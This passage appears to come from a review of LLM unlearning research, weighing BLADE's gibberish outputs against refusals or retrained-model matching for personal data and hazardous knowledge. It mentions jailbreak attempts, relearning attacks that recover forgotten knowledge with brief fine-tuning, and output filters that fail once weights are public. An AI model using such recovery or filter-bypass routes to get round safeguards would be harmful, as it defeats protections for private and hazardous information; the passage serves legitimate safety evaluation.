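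*BLADE* argues that a plausible wrong answer about private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge may mislead people, while an obviously meaningless reply deceives nobody. The same worry about false statements led Yuan and colleagues to reject the retrained model as a guide. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects is better off with "yourselvesilden" than with an invented list.

The paper adds that a developer could easily filter the model's output and replace the nonsense with a standard "I don't know" message. It doesn't test this, but a company that runs the model on its own servers could do it, since the abnormal uncertainty should be easy to detect. Zou and colleagues suggested a similar monitor for harmful requests. Such a filter gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave it out. It would also make the forgotten subject as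 easy to find as any other subject the model refuses to discuss.

*BLADE* is less convincing when it treats meaningless output as a sign that the knowledge is gone. The loss trains the model to be uncertain in its output, which may or may not erase the underlying knowledge. Fewer than 3% of jailbreak attempts on TOFU succeeded, but one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, which contains the answers, cut the method's combined score for forgetting and utility by 69% on average.

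The combined score itself rewards over-forgetting, because it favours gibberish over the fluent guesses of a model retrained without the data. With 20 authors to forget, BLADE scored 0.803 and the retrained model only 0.677, mainly because a fluent guess shares some wording with the true answer. The retrained model's replies had a ROUGE overlap of 0.379, against BLADE's 0.039.

The same gap appears in a membership test. In this version of the privacy-leakage score, a positive value means too much forgetting. BLADE scored 88.4 when forgetting two authors and 56.5 when forgetting twenty. The paper interprets these scores as clean forgetting because the model still does well on the retain set. But an observer could notice how unusual the model's answers about the forgotten authors look, even if its answers about other authors are good.

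### Personal data and hazardous knowledge

The case for matching the retrained model is strongest for personal data, because the fact that something was deleted can itself be private. Gibberish or a standard message can disclose what the model was made to forget, as refusals do in Au and colleagues' example of the clinical assistant. Matching the retrained model's replies avoids this, because the model then treats the forgotten fact like any other fact it never learned.

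If the retrained model would guess, however, matching it means inventing medical details about a real person. This conflict arises from how the model treats unfamiliar people in general. If the developer trained it to admit ignorance about anyone it doesn't know, the retrained model would also say "I don't know" about the forgotten patient, and that honest reply wouldn't stand out. LUNAR comes closest to this when it bases refusals on how the model responds to questions about imaginary places. To check the match, a tester would have to compare forgotten people with strangers, and forgotten facts with other facts the model lacks about the same person.

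Hazardous knowledge is different because the subject is rarely a secret. Developers announce that they have removed information on dangerous viruses, and WMDP is a public benchmark, so an attacker learns little from a refusal to discuss virology. There is also no retrained model to match. Substitute answers are a poor choice here because a student could be injured by following a believable but false laboratory procedure. A plain statement that the model won't or can't help is best, and gibberish is a tolerable fallback where no filter is available.

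An unlearned model's reply should make clear whether the model is withholding the answer or doesn't know it. If an attacker later recovers the answer with ten training examples, "I don't know" was false from the start, while "I can't discuss this" remains true.
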